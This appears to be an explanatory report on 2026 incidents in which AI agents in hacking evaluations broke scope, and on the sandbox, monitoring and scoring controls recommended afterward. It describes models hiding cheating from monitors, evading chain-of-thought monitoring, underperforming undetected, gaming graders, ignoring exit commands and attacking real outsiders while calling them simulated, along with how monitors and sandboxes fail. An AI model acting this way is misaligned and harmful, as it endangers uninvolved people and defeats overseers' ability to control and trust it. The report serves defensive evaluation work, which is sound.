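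GPT-6.2 Astra may be even harder to monitor than GPT-6 Astra. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI's safety documentation describes the newer model as better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. thezvi expects that this kind of monitoring has, or soon will have, little value where it matters most, though he accepts that monitors which read both reasoning and actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

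His forecast goes further than the evidence so far. A model that can evade a monitor in some tests won't necessarily do so in ordinary work, and monitors that read the model's reasoning caught two of Anthropic's three replayed incidents. But the trend is in the wrong direction, and it weakens any safety argument that depends on a model revealing its plans in writing.

### What a model can learn from its monitor

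Penalising a model when a monitor catches it cheating in training can make the problem worse, because the model can avoid the penalty by hiding its cheating instead of stopping.

Suppose a model solves a hard task honestly 20% of the time and earns one point for each success. It can also cheat, which always passes the automated test. A monitor catches 90% of open cheating and 10% of hidden cheating, and a run that it catches earns nothing. The average rewards are:

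| Behaviour | No penalty | Penalty when the monitor flags cheating | Loophole closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Open cheating | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Hidden cheating | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0 |

The penalty makes open cheating earn less than an honest attempt, as intended, but hidden cheating now earns by far the most. Without the penalty, cheating earns much more than an honest attempt, but hiding it earns nothing extra, so the developer can at least see the problem. The best solution is to close the loophole so that cheating earns nothing, whether open or hidden. This is harder than adding a penalty because somebody has to find and repair each flawed task.

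In OpenAI's 2025 experiment, models learned to hide their intentions when the company tried to use the monitor to discourage cheating, BGR reports. A drop in flags could then have meant either that the models were behaving better or that they were concealing more.

Anthropic keeps its monitor for cheating out of the training rewards, and can use the findings to fix the tasks instead. Keeping monitoring and rewards separate takes constant care. Anthropic found that several configuration errors had caused a fraction of its training runs to reward or penalise the chain of thought. In its April overhaul, it made all rewards and training environments conform to an agreed specification and added technical safeguards to prevent a recurrence.

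Models can also learn to please a grader in ways nobody planned. In February, Anthropic noticed that Claude Mythos Preview was addressing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that had never mentioned one. The model had also learned to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty by adding excessive disclaimers and caveats, which shows that training can reward the appearance of honesty instead of honesty itself. Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the environments and resumed from an earlier version.

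OpenAI uses flags to help decide whether a training run continues. This also creates some pressure to evade the monitor, because a version of the model that sets off fewer flags is more likely to be kept. But a few decisions by people should teach a model much less about evasion than a penalty in every run would. Those decisions are also safer if researchers look into why the number of flags fell before treating the drop as good news.

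Developers can also train directly for the behaviour they want. Anthropic takes an ordinary task, adds a legitimate obstacle that makes it impossible, and rewards the model only if it accepts failure without trying to get around the obstacle. Something still has to check whether the model tried, so the model still has some incentive to hide an attempt. But completing the task earns no reward, so the model no longer gains anything by cheating successfully.

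Anthropic tested this with two versions of Mythos 5 that shared the same earlier training, scoring each for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better. The version trained on more of these alignment tasks averaged about 2.8, compared with about 4.1 for the version Anthropic released. Less biased reasoning should also make monitoring easier, because biased reasoning is what misled Anthropic's offline monitor.

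Anthropic had some early tasks of this kind ready when it trained Mythos 5, but left them out of the final version, partly because it suspected they made the model lazy. Anthropic now regards leaving them out as a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusually poor behaviour.

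## What controls are recommended for outside testers?

An outside tester controls the machines, the task, the prompt and the monitor, but can't retrain the model and usually can't read its activations. The practices Anthropic published for its testing partners on August 31, 2026 cover all four, in roughly the order a tester would set up an exercise.

### Whom Anthropic's practices bind

The practices apply in full wherever a partner runs hacking evaluations with its own sandbox, agents or harness (the software that passes text to the model and runs its tool calls). In August, Anthropic wrote that it had asked partners to commit to them. In September, it wrote that partners must meet them before running pre-release models without cyber safeguards. A partner that refused would presumably lose access. Anthropic says it also follows the practices in its internal tests.

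Customers who use safeguarded models are exempt because classifiers already block prohibited hacking on those models in real time. In August, Anthropic was still developing companion practices for partners with access to Claude Mythos 5. Some of the rules for testers will be hard to apply to them, because defensive security work often takes place on real networks, where cutting off the internet could defeat the purpose of the work.

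The practices also cover only cyber-related evaluations. They don't apply to a tester who gives an agent a browser to measure something else, such as its ability to commit fraud, even though that agent could overstep too.

### Building and checking the sandbox

By default, the sandbox should have no internet access except a connection to the model's API, through which software sends text to the model and receives its replies. The agent needs this connection because the model runs on the developer's servers. With no other outside connection, a model that mistakes a real company for its target can't reach that company.

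Taken literally, this rule also bans a shared download service like the one OpenAI's agents used to exchange messages and reach the internet. Before the run begins, the tester has to install all the tools an agent might need.

The API key, a secret string that identifies the tester to the developer's servers, should stay outside the sandbox. An agent that could read the key could send its own requests to the model and start copies of the model that the tester's monitor does not cover. The tester can avoid this with a small relay program outside the sandbox that adds the key to each request.

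Anthropic wants partners to verify this configuration before every evaluation. In the July incidents, Anthropic had relied largely on the configuration as its only layer of defence, and nobody had confirmed it was correct. The check has to include the target machines, because Anthropic's research model reached the internet by routing its traffic through them, and a test from the agent's own machine alone might not have revealed the problem.

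Next, the model being tested should look for weaknesses in the sandbox. It first reads the configuration and points out possible flaws. Then the tester instructs it to try to escape, and to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise closely, the sandbox stays disconnected from the internet, and ideally it sits inside a second one. The second sandbox matters because the tester is asking a capable model to escape the first.

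Anthropic recommends a long rehearsal because an evaluation may involve thousands of runs. A rehearsal is also more efficient than waiting for an accident, since the model tries to get out from the start, while in an ordinary exercise it may try only when it is stuck. But a clean result shows only that this model found no way out in the time it had, so the tester would have to repeat the rehearsal for a stronger model.

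UK AISI was doing similar work before the incidents. In March 2026, it introduced SandboxEscapeBench, a set of tests for whether agents can break out of their sandboxes, and in July it described using frontier models to look for configuration errors in its own research platform. It also found that a sandbox can leak information even if the agent never leaves it. In April, it reported that an agent in one of its sandboxes had identified the institute by name, inferred who was operating it and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research, despite initial countermeasures.

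Some evaluations need internet access. When these involve pre-release models, Anthropic says it will work with testers to determine whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that leaves its scope. This standard is demanding, given how unevenly the existing monitors performed in replays. It also makes the monitor the main protection in tests where the agent can do the most damage.

### Making sure the task can be solved

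Anthropic asks testers to confirm that each challenge is solvable in principle, because an agent given an impossible task often looks for a solution elsewhere. The simplest way to confirm this is for a person to solve the challenge from start to finish in the same environment.

A task can become impossible after testing begins, so one check before the first run isn't enough. The research model's target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours, while the model was still working. The early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable by assigning it a network address that conflicted with another machine's. A tester could deal with both problems by having software check throughout the run that the target still responds, and pause the run if it doesn't.

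Agents also need a way to give up. Opus 4.6 recognised that its task had become impossible and used a command to abort it, but the command failed because of an error in Anthropic's harness. The model tried to give up seven more times during a run in which it broke into outside systems.

Anthropic later tested an exit command on the research model's transcript. The researchers edited the instructions to say that the model could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed and it gave a valid reason. When they restarted the run from the point where the target had gone down, the model always quit within four turns. When they restarted it from the point where the model was debating whether the internet was real, it quit within ten turns only 40% of the time.

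The evidence is only one transcript, but adding an exit command would take little work. Anthropic does not include one in its list of practices for partners, and probably should. The main drawback is that a model might quit a task that is merely difficult, so someone has to check the reasons it gives.

### Why boundaries should be instructions

Every prompt should state the targets, the permitted actions and the parts of the network that the model may use. Anthropic wants testers to phrase these boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims, such as "You do not have internet access".

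The two sentences have different effects when the sandbox has a fault. If the internet turns out to be available, the claim is false, and it includes no rule about what to do next. The model could conclude that the tester made a mistake, or that the websites are part of an elaborate simulation and attacking them is harmless. Anthropic thinks its own false claim may have led Claude to question whether the systems it saw were real.

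The instruction still applies even if someone has left a connection open. It also lets the monitor treat any visit to a public website as a violation, without having to work out what the model believed.

The best evidence that a prohibition can change a model's behaviour comes from Anthropic's replay of the run in which Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company. Researchers restarted the model from the recorded run, with or without adding to the text it had read, and measured how often it acted against the company.

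| Addition to the transcript | Only read pages or data | Changed data, scanned, or tried to bypass a login | Any action against the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.9% | 20.8% | About 69% |
| A registration record showing that the company had existed for years | 50.0% | 16.7% | About 67% |
| A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | 20.8% | 2.1% | About 23% |
| A note from the operator that prohibited access | 0% | 0% | 0% |

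More evidence that the company was real made almost no difference, because Opus 4.7 had already recognised that it was. When researchers interrupted the run to ask, it answered that the company was real 89% of the time and that it had permission 75% of the time. It rated an arrangement between the organisers and the company as the most likely explanation. It questioned ownership or permission on its own in only 1.5% of reruns, but when researchers asked who had authorised the attack, it answered every time that nobody had. The model could therefore reason correctly about permission, but almost never did unless the text raised the subject.

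The notice on the company's system reduced the more serious actions by about 90%, but the model still often browsed the site or read data. Only the operator's note stopped it completely. The note was more forceful than the notice and came from the person in charge, so the experiment can't show which difference mattered more.

These figures come from one transcript of one model. The percentages are all multiples of 1/48, which suggests about 48 reruns per condition. If so, the difference between 69% and 67% is one rerun, and a result of 0% is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. The experiment supports Anthropic's advice on wording only indirectly, because it compared a prohibition with no prohibition rather than an instruction with a claim.

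### How long a written boundary lasts

Opus 4.7 read the operator's note when it was deciding what to do. A scope written at the start of the prompt might be much less effective by the time the agent has to apply it. In the original run, Opus 4.7 spent about 1,800 actions on its proper target before it found the real company.

Anthropic measured this fading in the transcript of Mythos 5, the model that published a malicious package. It restarted the model near its harmful actions and inserted a message saying that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Without the message, the model never stopped. When the message was the last thing it had read, it stopped immediately 90% of the time. This fell to 55% one turn after the message, 45% after two turns and 40% after three. Anthropic saw the same pattern in the other two incidents it studied in depth.

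Three turns are very few in a run of nearly 1,900 actions. But these replays began when the model was already attacking, and Anthropic suspects it kept going partly out of momentum. A scope may work better if the model reads it before it commits to a course of action, because it would have no momentum to overcome.

Anthropic's simulated exercises give some reason to doubt that. In one, the prompt stated the scope, but the only solution lay outside it. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of cases. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, were willing to do so in roughly 30%. Anthropic is unsure how far these rates apply to real systems, since the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated.

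A tester could have the harness repeat the scope regularly, and always after the agent summarises its earlier work, because the summary might drop the original wording. These reminders should help, but not enough to rely on. Even if a reminder stopped 90% of runs that were going wrong, it would have only about a 35% chance of stopping all of ten such runs.

### Monitoring the exercise and ending it

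Anthropic asks testers to monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network activity continuously. The monitor can be a model or a set of rules, and testers must give it the scope of the exercise. If a run goes outside that scope, the monitor should alert a person and end the run.

In a sealed sandbox, the most important violation to detect is any attempt to connect to something other than the model's API or the listed targets. A simple rule can detect this without any analysis of the agent's plan, and false alarms should be rare because nothing in the exercise requires such a connection.

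Preventing a violation is safer than ending the run afterward, because by then the agent's first forbidden action may already have done damage. Anthropic's own classifier blocks the tool call before it runs, but Anthropic's rules for partners do not explicitly require this. A tester can get much of the same protection by setting the network to refuse every connection that isn't on the approved list. The monitor is then needed mainly for violations that network restrictions cannot stop, such as an agent's attack on the sandbox itself.

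Reviewers also need a rule for cases where a flagged agent claims that its target wasn't real. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), the institute's technical report on its July incident, found that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated, and found similar results in models from other developers. It recommends that testers treat harmful behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even if the model reasons that nothing is real. Under this advice, a reviewer would not dismiss a flag just because the agent wrote that the company was fictional.

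### The UK institute's new rules for itself

UK AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after its July incident and promised to make three changes before resuming them: tighter controls on internet access, live monitoring, and a reassessment of how it designs evaluations and their environments. On October 1, UK AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had made all three, with support from the National Cyber Security Centre, and could resume most of its evaluation work that week. It describes this as a first phase.

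The changes match what went wrong in July and overlap heavily with Anthropic's practices. The main difference is that Anthropic's default is no internet access, while UK AISI had deliberately connected its agents.

On October 12, UK AISI published a post on the technical best practices it considers most urgent and how it will work with industry to develop them. The post is about organisations that develop frontier models, so it is less directly relevant to outside testers than the October 1 changes.

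Smaller testers may get more practical help from the institute's Engineering Playbook, released in June. UK AISI says that other evaluators can use its five layers as a reference design for their own platforms, that parts of the design have open-source code, and that a single researcher can adopt individual components. But the Playbook came out before the incidents, so anyone who builds on it should check the design against the October changes.

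UK AISI (2026) reports that an international network of government institutes also finished its first best-practice document in July. Its members include the UK, the US, Japan, Kenya and the European Union. They met in Seoul the same month the incidents began to become public, so the document is very unlikely to reflect what testers learned from them.

### The US agencies' ten practices

On October 16, the US standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents when organisations train or evaluate AI agents. The document refers throughout to "super intelligence", or SI, because a recent executive order tells agencies to use that term in place of "artificial intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

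The NIST unit that worked on the document was until recently the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). The practices draw partly on the unit's experience of testing frontier models.

The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports that the agencies advise operators to design their controls assuming that agents will often find and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities. Agents should have access only to what the task needs. Any network connections should be on a strict list and pass through a monitored gateway. Where possible, the machines should be single-use, which also prevents an agent from leaving messages or hidden access for a later run. The agencies pay particular attention to channels through which an agent could copy a model or run one without monitoring,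 which is a good reason to keep API keys out of the sandbox.

The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* describes several steps that go beyond Anthropic's list. Operators can plant canaries, which are decoys, such as fake passwords, that no legitimate run would touch. Any use of one reveals that an agent has gone out of bounds. Operators should red-team their monitors as well as their sandboxes. They should also have a policy for shutting down if a monitor fails or someone tampers with it. Without that policy, a run could continue unmonitored for hours, and the agent itself might have caused the outage.

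After an incident, operators should preserve the model's weights and the environment as far as an investigation needs them. Before restarting any agents, they should check that the monitors, logging, network lists and shutdown mechanisms work, and senior leadership should be satisfied with the level of risk. An outside tester normally has no copy of the weights, so it would have to ask the developer to preserve that version of the model.

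The agencies also define an "SI control incident" as an event in which one or more agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's limits on the task or on human oversight. A near-miss is an event that stops short of this but carries a foreseeable or imminent risk of it. The agencies ask organisations to report both voluntarily. Reporting near-misses is useful because testers should see many more of them than incidents, and can learn from them before anybody gets hurt.

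The definition excludes actions caused by an outside attacker, for example through hidden instructions in a web page, because it treats those actions as instructed. An executive at the security company Mitiga criticises this in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*. He also objects that the document's monitoring layers include the model, the harness, the host machine and the network, but not the accounts and access tokens through which an agent acts. Excluding these attacks probably matters less in a sealed sandbox, where few outsiders can plant anything, than in a test with internet access. A tester should stop a hijacked agent however the report classifies the event.

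His advice to keep records out of the agent's reach also applies to testers. Logs on the machine that receives a connection are harder for an agent to falsify than records inside its own sandbox. He also argues that the agencies neglect the victims, and notes that OpenAI took 84 days to notify Australia of one breach. Testers should probably decide before an exercise who would contact an affected company, because the developer and the tester could each assume the other will.

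NIST plans to revise its core incident-response guidance to cover harm from misuse and malfunction as well as attacks on AI systems, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. Participants at a NIST workshop warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can react, which supports Anthropic's rule that the monitor should end the run itself.

### Records that outlast the contract

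Anthropic's four incidents and a similar one at OpenAI occurred in an environment from Irregular. The company has traced the incidents its customers disclosed to the same underlying issue in one evaluation scenario. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* reports that Irregular fixed the issue and notified the affected parties. Irregular has since described further work on documenting its set-ups, sharing forensic evidence and revalidating its environments. Anthropic says the January incident occurred in a different challenge in the same environment, so a tester who finds a fault in one exercise should recheck the others that share its infrastructure.

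The SC Media commentary argues that testing contracts usually cover scope, credentials and stopping conditions, but are written on the assumption that the environment works as both sides believe. If a tester discovers three months after a test that a setting was wrong, the customer needs to know whether its runs were affected. The tester can answer only if it recorded which version and configuration each run used, who approved it and what changed afterwards.

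Such records would also have helped Anthropic, whose first search missed the January incident.

### How the recommendations compare

OpenAI's rules for its own research are a useful comparison because OpenAI runs the whole environment itself. It trains frontier models without live internet access and isolates models with sandboxes, virtual machines and barriers that cut off the entire cluster. Teams of its strongest models continuously try to reach the internet, escape, or contact agents they should be isolated from. Testing for contact with other agents goes further than Anthropic's rehearsal, in which a model only tries to get out.

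| Issued by | Applies to | Main controls | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, August 2026 | Partners that run cyber evaluations of its pre-release models with reduced safeguards | No internet by default; keys outside the sandbox; checks before every evaluation; supervised escape attempts; solvable tasks; written scope; live monitor that ends the run | Required of partners |
| UK AISI, October 2026 | Its own evaluations | Tighter internet controls; live monitoring; reassessed evaluations and environments | Self-imposed |
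| NIST, NSA and CISA, October 2026 | Organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents | Strict network lists; single-use machines; canaries; shutdown policies; preserved evidence; checks before restart; incident and near-miss reports | Voluntary |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | Its own research | No live internet in frontier training; several layers of isolation; continuous escape attempts by its strongest models | Self-imposed |
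| Irregular, 2026 | Its own environments | Documented set-ups; shared forensic evidence; revalidated environments | Self-imposed |

### One exercise from preparation to shutdown

Suppose a testing company has to measure how well an unreleased model can break into a small business's network. It plans 300 runs of up to 12 hours each, with 20 running at a time. That is about seven and a half days of continuous work, so it needs someone on call at night. (The company, the exercise and everything that happens in it are invented.)

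The target is a fictional dairy with a web server and a database that holds the flag. Before building anything, the tester searches for the dairy's name, finds that a real company uses it, and chooses a different name. The tester also gives every machine an address ending in .test, which internet standards reserve for testing, so no real website can have the same address.

The tester installs the hacking tools in the sandbox and closes every outside connection except the one to the model's API, which goes through a relay that holds the API key. An engineer then tries to open a public website from each machine. The attempt fails on the agent's machine, as it should, but succeeds on the database server because somebody left its automatic updates on. The engineer closes that connection and repeats the whole check.

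The next step is a rehearsal in a second sandbox, where the model reads the configuration and then tries to escape while two engineers watch. It fails, but it reports that all the runs save files to one shared server, where an agent could leave notes for later runs. The tester then gives each run its own storage.

Another engineer captures the flag by the intended route in three hours, which proves that the task is solvable. While solving it, she notices that the target machines shut down after eight hours, although a run can last 12, so the tester extends the machines' lifetime to 16 hours.

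The prompt lists the two permitted machines and continues: "Do not access the internet or any other system. If a listed machine stops responding, use the exit command. There is no penalty for stopping." The monitor receives the same text, and the harness repeats it to the agent whenever the agent summarises its work. The engineer also tests the exit command.

The tester sets up a network gateway that refuses any connection that isn't on the approved list and ends the run, and a monitoring model that checks the agent's reasoning and tool calls against the test's scope. The tester also plants a canary, a fake administrator password that gives no access. In a drill, a staff member plays the agent and tries to reach a forbidden machine. The run ends within seconds, but the alert goes to a colleague who is on holiday. The tester corrects the rota, then switches off the monitoring model to confirm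 that runs stop when it is off.

The first ten runs go well, and staff read every transcript in full. Six hours into run 140, the agent's attempts crash the web server. The agent ignores the exit command, reasons that the flag may be on a backup machine, and tries the fake password on the server that the tester uses to manage the exercise. The gateway refuses the connection and ends the run. The canary sets off a separate alarm, and the engineer on call gets both alerts.

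She has written authority to act, so she pauses the other 19 runs without calling anyone first. Before anybody rebuilds the machines, she saves copies of them along with the transcript and the gateway's logs. She records the attempt as harmful behaviour even though the agent had written that the management server was probably part of the simulation.

Because the gateway stopped the connection, the tester classes the event as a near-miss under the US definition. The same day, it tells the developer and asks the developer to preserve that version of the model. It also sends a voluntary report to the US agencies. The tester then finds that the 139 earlier runs all used the same configuration, and reviews them for milder attempts. As a lasting fix, software now checks the web server every minute and ends the run if the server stays down.

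Before restarting, an engineer confirms that the gateway, the monitoring model, the logs and the stop command all work, and a senior manager approves the remaining runs. When the last run finishes, the tester cancels the API key and destroys the machines. The tester keeps the transcripts, the logs and a record of the configuration behind each run. If somebody finds another fault in the sandbox three months later, the tester can use these records to tell the developer which of the 300 runs it affected.

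## Do the controls make the tests less informative?

Controls can make a test less informative, depending on what the test is meant to measure. A capability test measures what a model can do when it tries, such as whether it can break into a company's network. A restraint test measures whether the model respects limits when breaking them would help. A sealed sandbox makes a capability test somewhat less realistic, but it affects a restraint test much more, because an agent that can't reach a real company never has to decide whether to leave it alone.

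### Testing without the internet

A real attacker can look up documentation and download tools. According to OpenAI's account of the July test, AISI left internet access on partly to bring conditions closer to those of a human attacker. If a sealed sandbox lacks a tool that the agent could have found online in a minute, the agent may fail a task it could complete in the real world. Testers can install common tools in advance, but they can't predict everything an agent will need.

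Strong models seem able to manage without internet access. In December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. AISI kept the internet off, but GPT-6.2 Astra still solved the exercise in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes how the models built or repaired their own tools during the exercise.

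GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. This is harder to interpret, because it might have succeeded with something from the internet. Only a success in a sealed sandbox settles whether the model has the ability. This is awkward for a developer that wants to show a model is safe to release, because it would rely on the failures as evidence.

Other departures from reality may be bigger than the missing internet access. Zero Energy had automated protection but no security staff to respond to an attack, and AISI had turned off one set of Windows protections for technical reasons. The network also had no real users or cloud services. Adding a defender might make the exercise more realistic than internet access would, without putting outsiders at risk.

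### A simulated internet as a substitute

A simulated internet lets testers see whether an agent oversteps without harming anyone. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes AISI's version, in which none of the websites exist. When the agent opens a page or runs a command, a second language model makes up a plausible response, and the agent chooses its next step based on it. If the agent notices a mistake in a response, the second model can rewind the exercise and try again.

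AISI used this method to test GPT-6 Astra before its release, with the cyber classifiers off. A model wrote 100 scenarios modelled on recent incidents, and the researchers ran each one five times, for up to 200 turns. The agent received a difficult hacking exercise, a list of permitted networks and usually a summary of earlier attempts, all of which had failed. The scenarios made it look as if someone had left internet access on by accident. The suggested next steps did not mention attacking anyone outside the exercise.

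According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), 29.2% of Astra's runs included a complete supply-chain attack, in which the agent tried to put malicious code into an outside software project that it thought its target might use. The rate was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and GPT-5.5 never completed an attack. The rates could have been higher with more time, since many runs ended while the agent was still trying to create an account. However, the model was tested without the safeguards that OpenAI gives the released product, which would probably have blocked much of this activity.

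Anthropic ran its own simulated exercise, which could only be solved by going outside the scope. It counted runs in which a model took at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity, planting malicious software, deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system. Mythos 5 did so in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. These figures can't be used to rank Anthropic's models against OpenAI's, because Anthropic counted runs in which a model only faked an identity, while AISI's 29.2% includes only runs that got as far as delivering malicious code.

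OpenAI's own tests of Astra had the opposite result to AISI's. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. OpenAI's and AISI's results could both be right, because a model can behave better in everyday coding and worse in a hacking exercise where everything else has failed. But Astra is less likely than Sol to write incriminating information in its reasoning, so some of the drop in flags may come from the monitor missing more misbehaviour.

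Simulations are much less useful for measuring capability. When an agent tries a new attack, the simulator has to predict whether it would work, and may be wrong. Anthropic avoided this problem in a simulation of the Hugging Face attack by making the break-ins easy, so the test measured willingness instead of skill. None of the eight production models it tested carried out the attack, but a version of Opus 4.8 trained in environments that encourage cheating did so in 38% of runs.

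### When the model suspects a test

Anthropic doubts how far its 82%, 31% and 33% figures apply to the real world, mainly because the models were right that nothing was real. An agent that attacks people it correctly identifies as fake might not attack real people. In 76% of the runs in which Mythos 5 caused severe harm, it treated the whole environment as simulated. In the other 24%, it treated the infrastructure as real but described the people it dealt with as bots or actors. Flaws in a simulation can also reveal that it is fake, such as messages from supposed humans that read as though a language model wrote them.

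Anthropic has two more reasons for doubt. The model that ran the simulation was trying to draw out bad behaviour, so the rates are probably higher than they would be in a fixed environment. Anthropic also doesn't know how often impossible tasks and unclear permissions come up in ordinary use. If one task in 10,000 had these conditions, a rate of 31% would mean about three harmful runs per 100,000 tasks.

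But the July incidents make it hard to dismiss these results, although they don't make the exact percentages any more reliable. Mythos 5 was on the real internet then, and it still described what it found there as simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that some models make similar statements even in ordinary deployment. If a model harms people whenever it thinks they are fake, it is dangerous unless it can reliably tell when they are real.

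Suspicion can also make a model behave better. In one of AISI's replays of its July incident, Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because the model recognised that its alignment might be under test, which generally leads models not to attack. Since a model may act worse if it suspects that the targets are fake and better if it suspects that someone is judging its behaviour, testers can't correct for suspicion by simply adjusting the measured rate upward or downward. AISI left GPT-6 Astra out of its replays because the model noticed the simulation too often.

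Visible controls could add to this problem. An agent could take a password that looks planted, or a reminder of the scope every few turns, as a sign that somebody is watching. OpenAI calls it "oversight gaming" when a model reasons about how it will be graded or monitored, then acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the meaning of the result. Testers can reduce these signs by hiding monitors from the agent and making a blocked connection look like an ordinary network failure.

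A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters less in a capability test, as long as the model still tries its best. When OpenAI's researchers pushed Astra to evade its monitors, it could underperform on purpose without being detected. A low score from a model that can do this is therefore weaker evidence that it lacks the ability being tested.

### What a written scope changes

Souly and colleagues measured the effect of adding one sentence to the prompt: "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope." They used the ten scenarios in which Astra had overstepped most often in early testing. Astra acted against outside targets in 26 of 50 runs without the sentence and in 4 of 49 with it.

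The sentence makes an exercise much safer but also makes overstepping much harder to observe. At a rate of four in 49, a tester who did 20 runs would have an 18% chance of seeing no overstepping, compared with almost zero at the original rate.

Whether to include the sentence depends on what the tester wants to know. Without it, the test shows how the model treats a boundary that the prompt implies but doesn't spell out. This matters in ordinary use because users rarely list everything an agent must not do. With the sentence, the test shows whether the model obeys a clear rule, and each violation is more worrying because it is harder to blame on ambiguity. A tester could run both versions, using the vaguer one only in simulation. A capability test should always state the scope, since an agent doesn't need to attack outsiders to show it can hack the intended target.

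The automated replies in a test can also affect the result. In the same ten scenarios, Astra asked for permission to take a specific action in 82% of runs. Nobody was there to answer, so the software sent its standard reply, which told the model to proceed using its best judgement. Astra treated this as permission in 44% of runs, sometimes after noting that the message was probably automated. Some of the overstepping may come from the reply's wording. Testers could replace the reply with one saying that no one is available and that the original limits still apply.

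### How to score a stopped run

A monitor that ends runs affects long tasks the most. In Zero Energy, the median run took 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. If a monitor mistakenly ended 1% of the remaining runs every hour, it would stop about 14% of runs that needed 15.4 hours and 35% of those that needed 42.6. If the tester counted these as failures, the slower model would look much less capable, even if both models could succeed in every run. Similarly, UK AISI has found that raising the limit on computing changes the capability that a test measures.

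The choice of scoring can even change which of two models looks more capable. Suppose a tester gives two models 20 runs each. Model A solves eight and fails six, and the monitor stops the other six because the model attacks a machine outside the scope. Model B solves ten and fails ten. Their success rates would be:

| How the tester counts stopped runs | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| As failures | 40% (8 of 20) | 50% |
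| As missing | 57% (8 of 14) | 50% |
| As successes | 70% (14 of 20) | 50% |

The tester should first find out why each run stopped. If the cause had nothing to do with the model, the tester can reasonably leave the run out. AISI did this with one GPT-6 Astra run that an infrastructure problem cut short, so the result was 11 out of 11. Counting that run as a failure would have made it 11 out of 12, or 92%.

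Excluding stopped runs from the score is misleading when the model's own behaviour caused the stop. Agents often go out of scope because they are stuck, so excluding those runs tends to remove the hardest ones and inflate the score. Counting them as failures can make the score too low, because Model A might have solved some of the tasks within the rules if it had continued. Counting them as successes assumes that every stopped run would have succeeded.

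For a capability test, the tester should report that Model A solved eight tasks, failed six and was stopped on six, and give the success rate as somewhere between 40% and 70%. If a decision depends on where in that range the rate lies, the tester could restart the stopped runs from saved copies, with the forbidden route closed. The tester would have to report those results separately because the conditions would have changed.

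For a restraint test, the six stopped runs are the main finding, since they show that Model A overstepped in 30% of its runs. The tester should include each one in the results unless a reviewer finds that the monitor was wrong to stop it.

Completed runs need checking too, because an agent may have found the flag by forbidden means. AISI defines cheating as an out-of-scope or explicitly prohibited action taken to achieve the task's goal. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol attempted to cheat in 12.6% of AISI's cyber test runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. If cheating succeeds, the run may show real hacking skill, but not the skill the exercise was designed to measure.

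### Controls that remove false results

Some controls make a capability test more accurate. For example, checking that the target still responds makes the exercise safer and the score more accurate. Without this check, if the target crashes in 10 out of 100 runs, a model that can solve 60% of the working exercises will score 54%, because the score also reflects the reliability of the machines.

In Zero Energy, an undetected error in the router's settings let the models pose as machines already inside the network, so they didn't have to break in from outside first. The results therefore show what the models can do once inside the network, but not whether they could have broken in. AISI plans to test both starting points in the next version. A check of the network before the first run might have caught the error.

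Restraint tests sometimes need conditions that would be faults in a capability test. For example, a task with no permitted solution can show whether a model will break a rule or give up. Anthropic acknowledges that before the incidents it had never tested a model on a hacking exercise that both lacked a solution within its scope and had conflicting signs about whether it was real. It now includes such exercises in its tests before release.

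| Condition | Capability test | Restraint test |
|---|---|---|
| Task | A person has confirmed that it is solvable | Sometimes impossible within the rules |
| Internet | Off, with tools installed beforehand | Simulated |
| Scope | Always explicit | Explicit in some runs, vague in others |
| Run stopped for overstepping | Unfinished, reported separately | Counts as an overstep once a reviewer confirms it |

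Separating the tests doesn't reveal everything that live internet access might. The simulations copy failures that developers already know about, and developers learned of several of these only because agents reached real systems. AISI describes finding new kinds of failure as an urgent and unsolved problem. But people who never agreed to take part bore the risk of those discoveries, so this limitation is a weak argument for leaving connections open and a better one for varying the simulations widely.

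### Delays and the burden on testers

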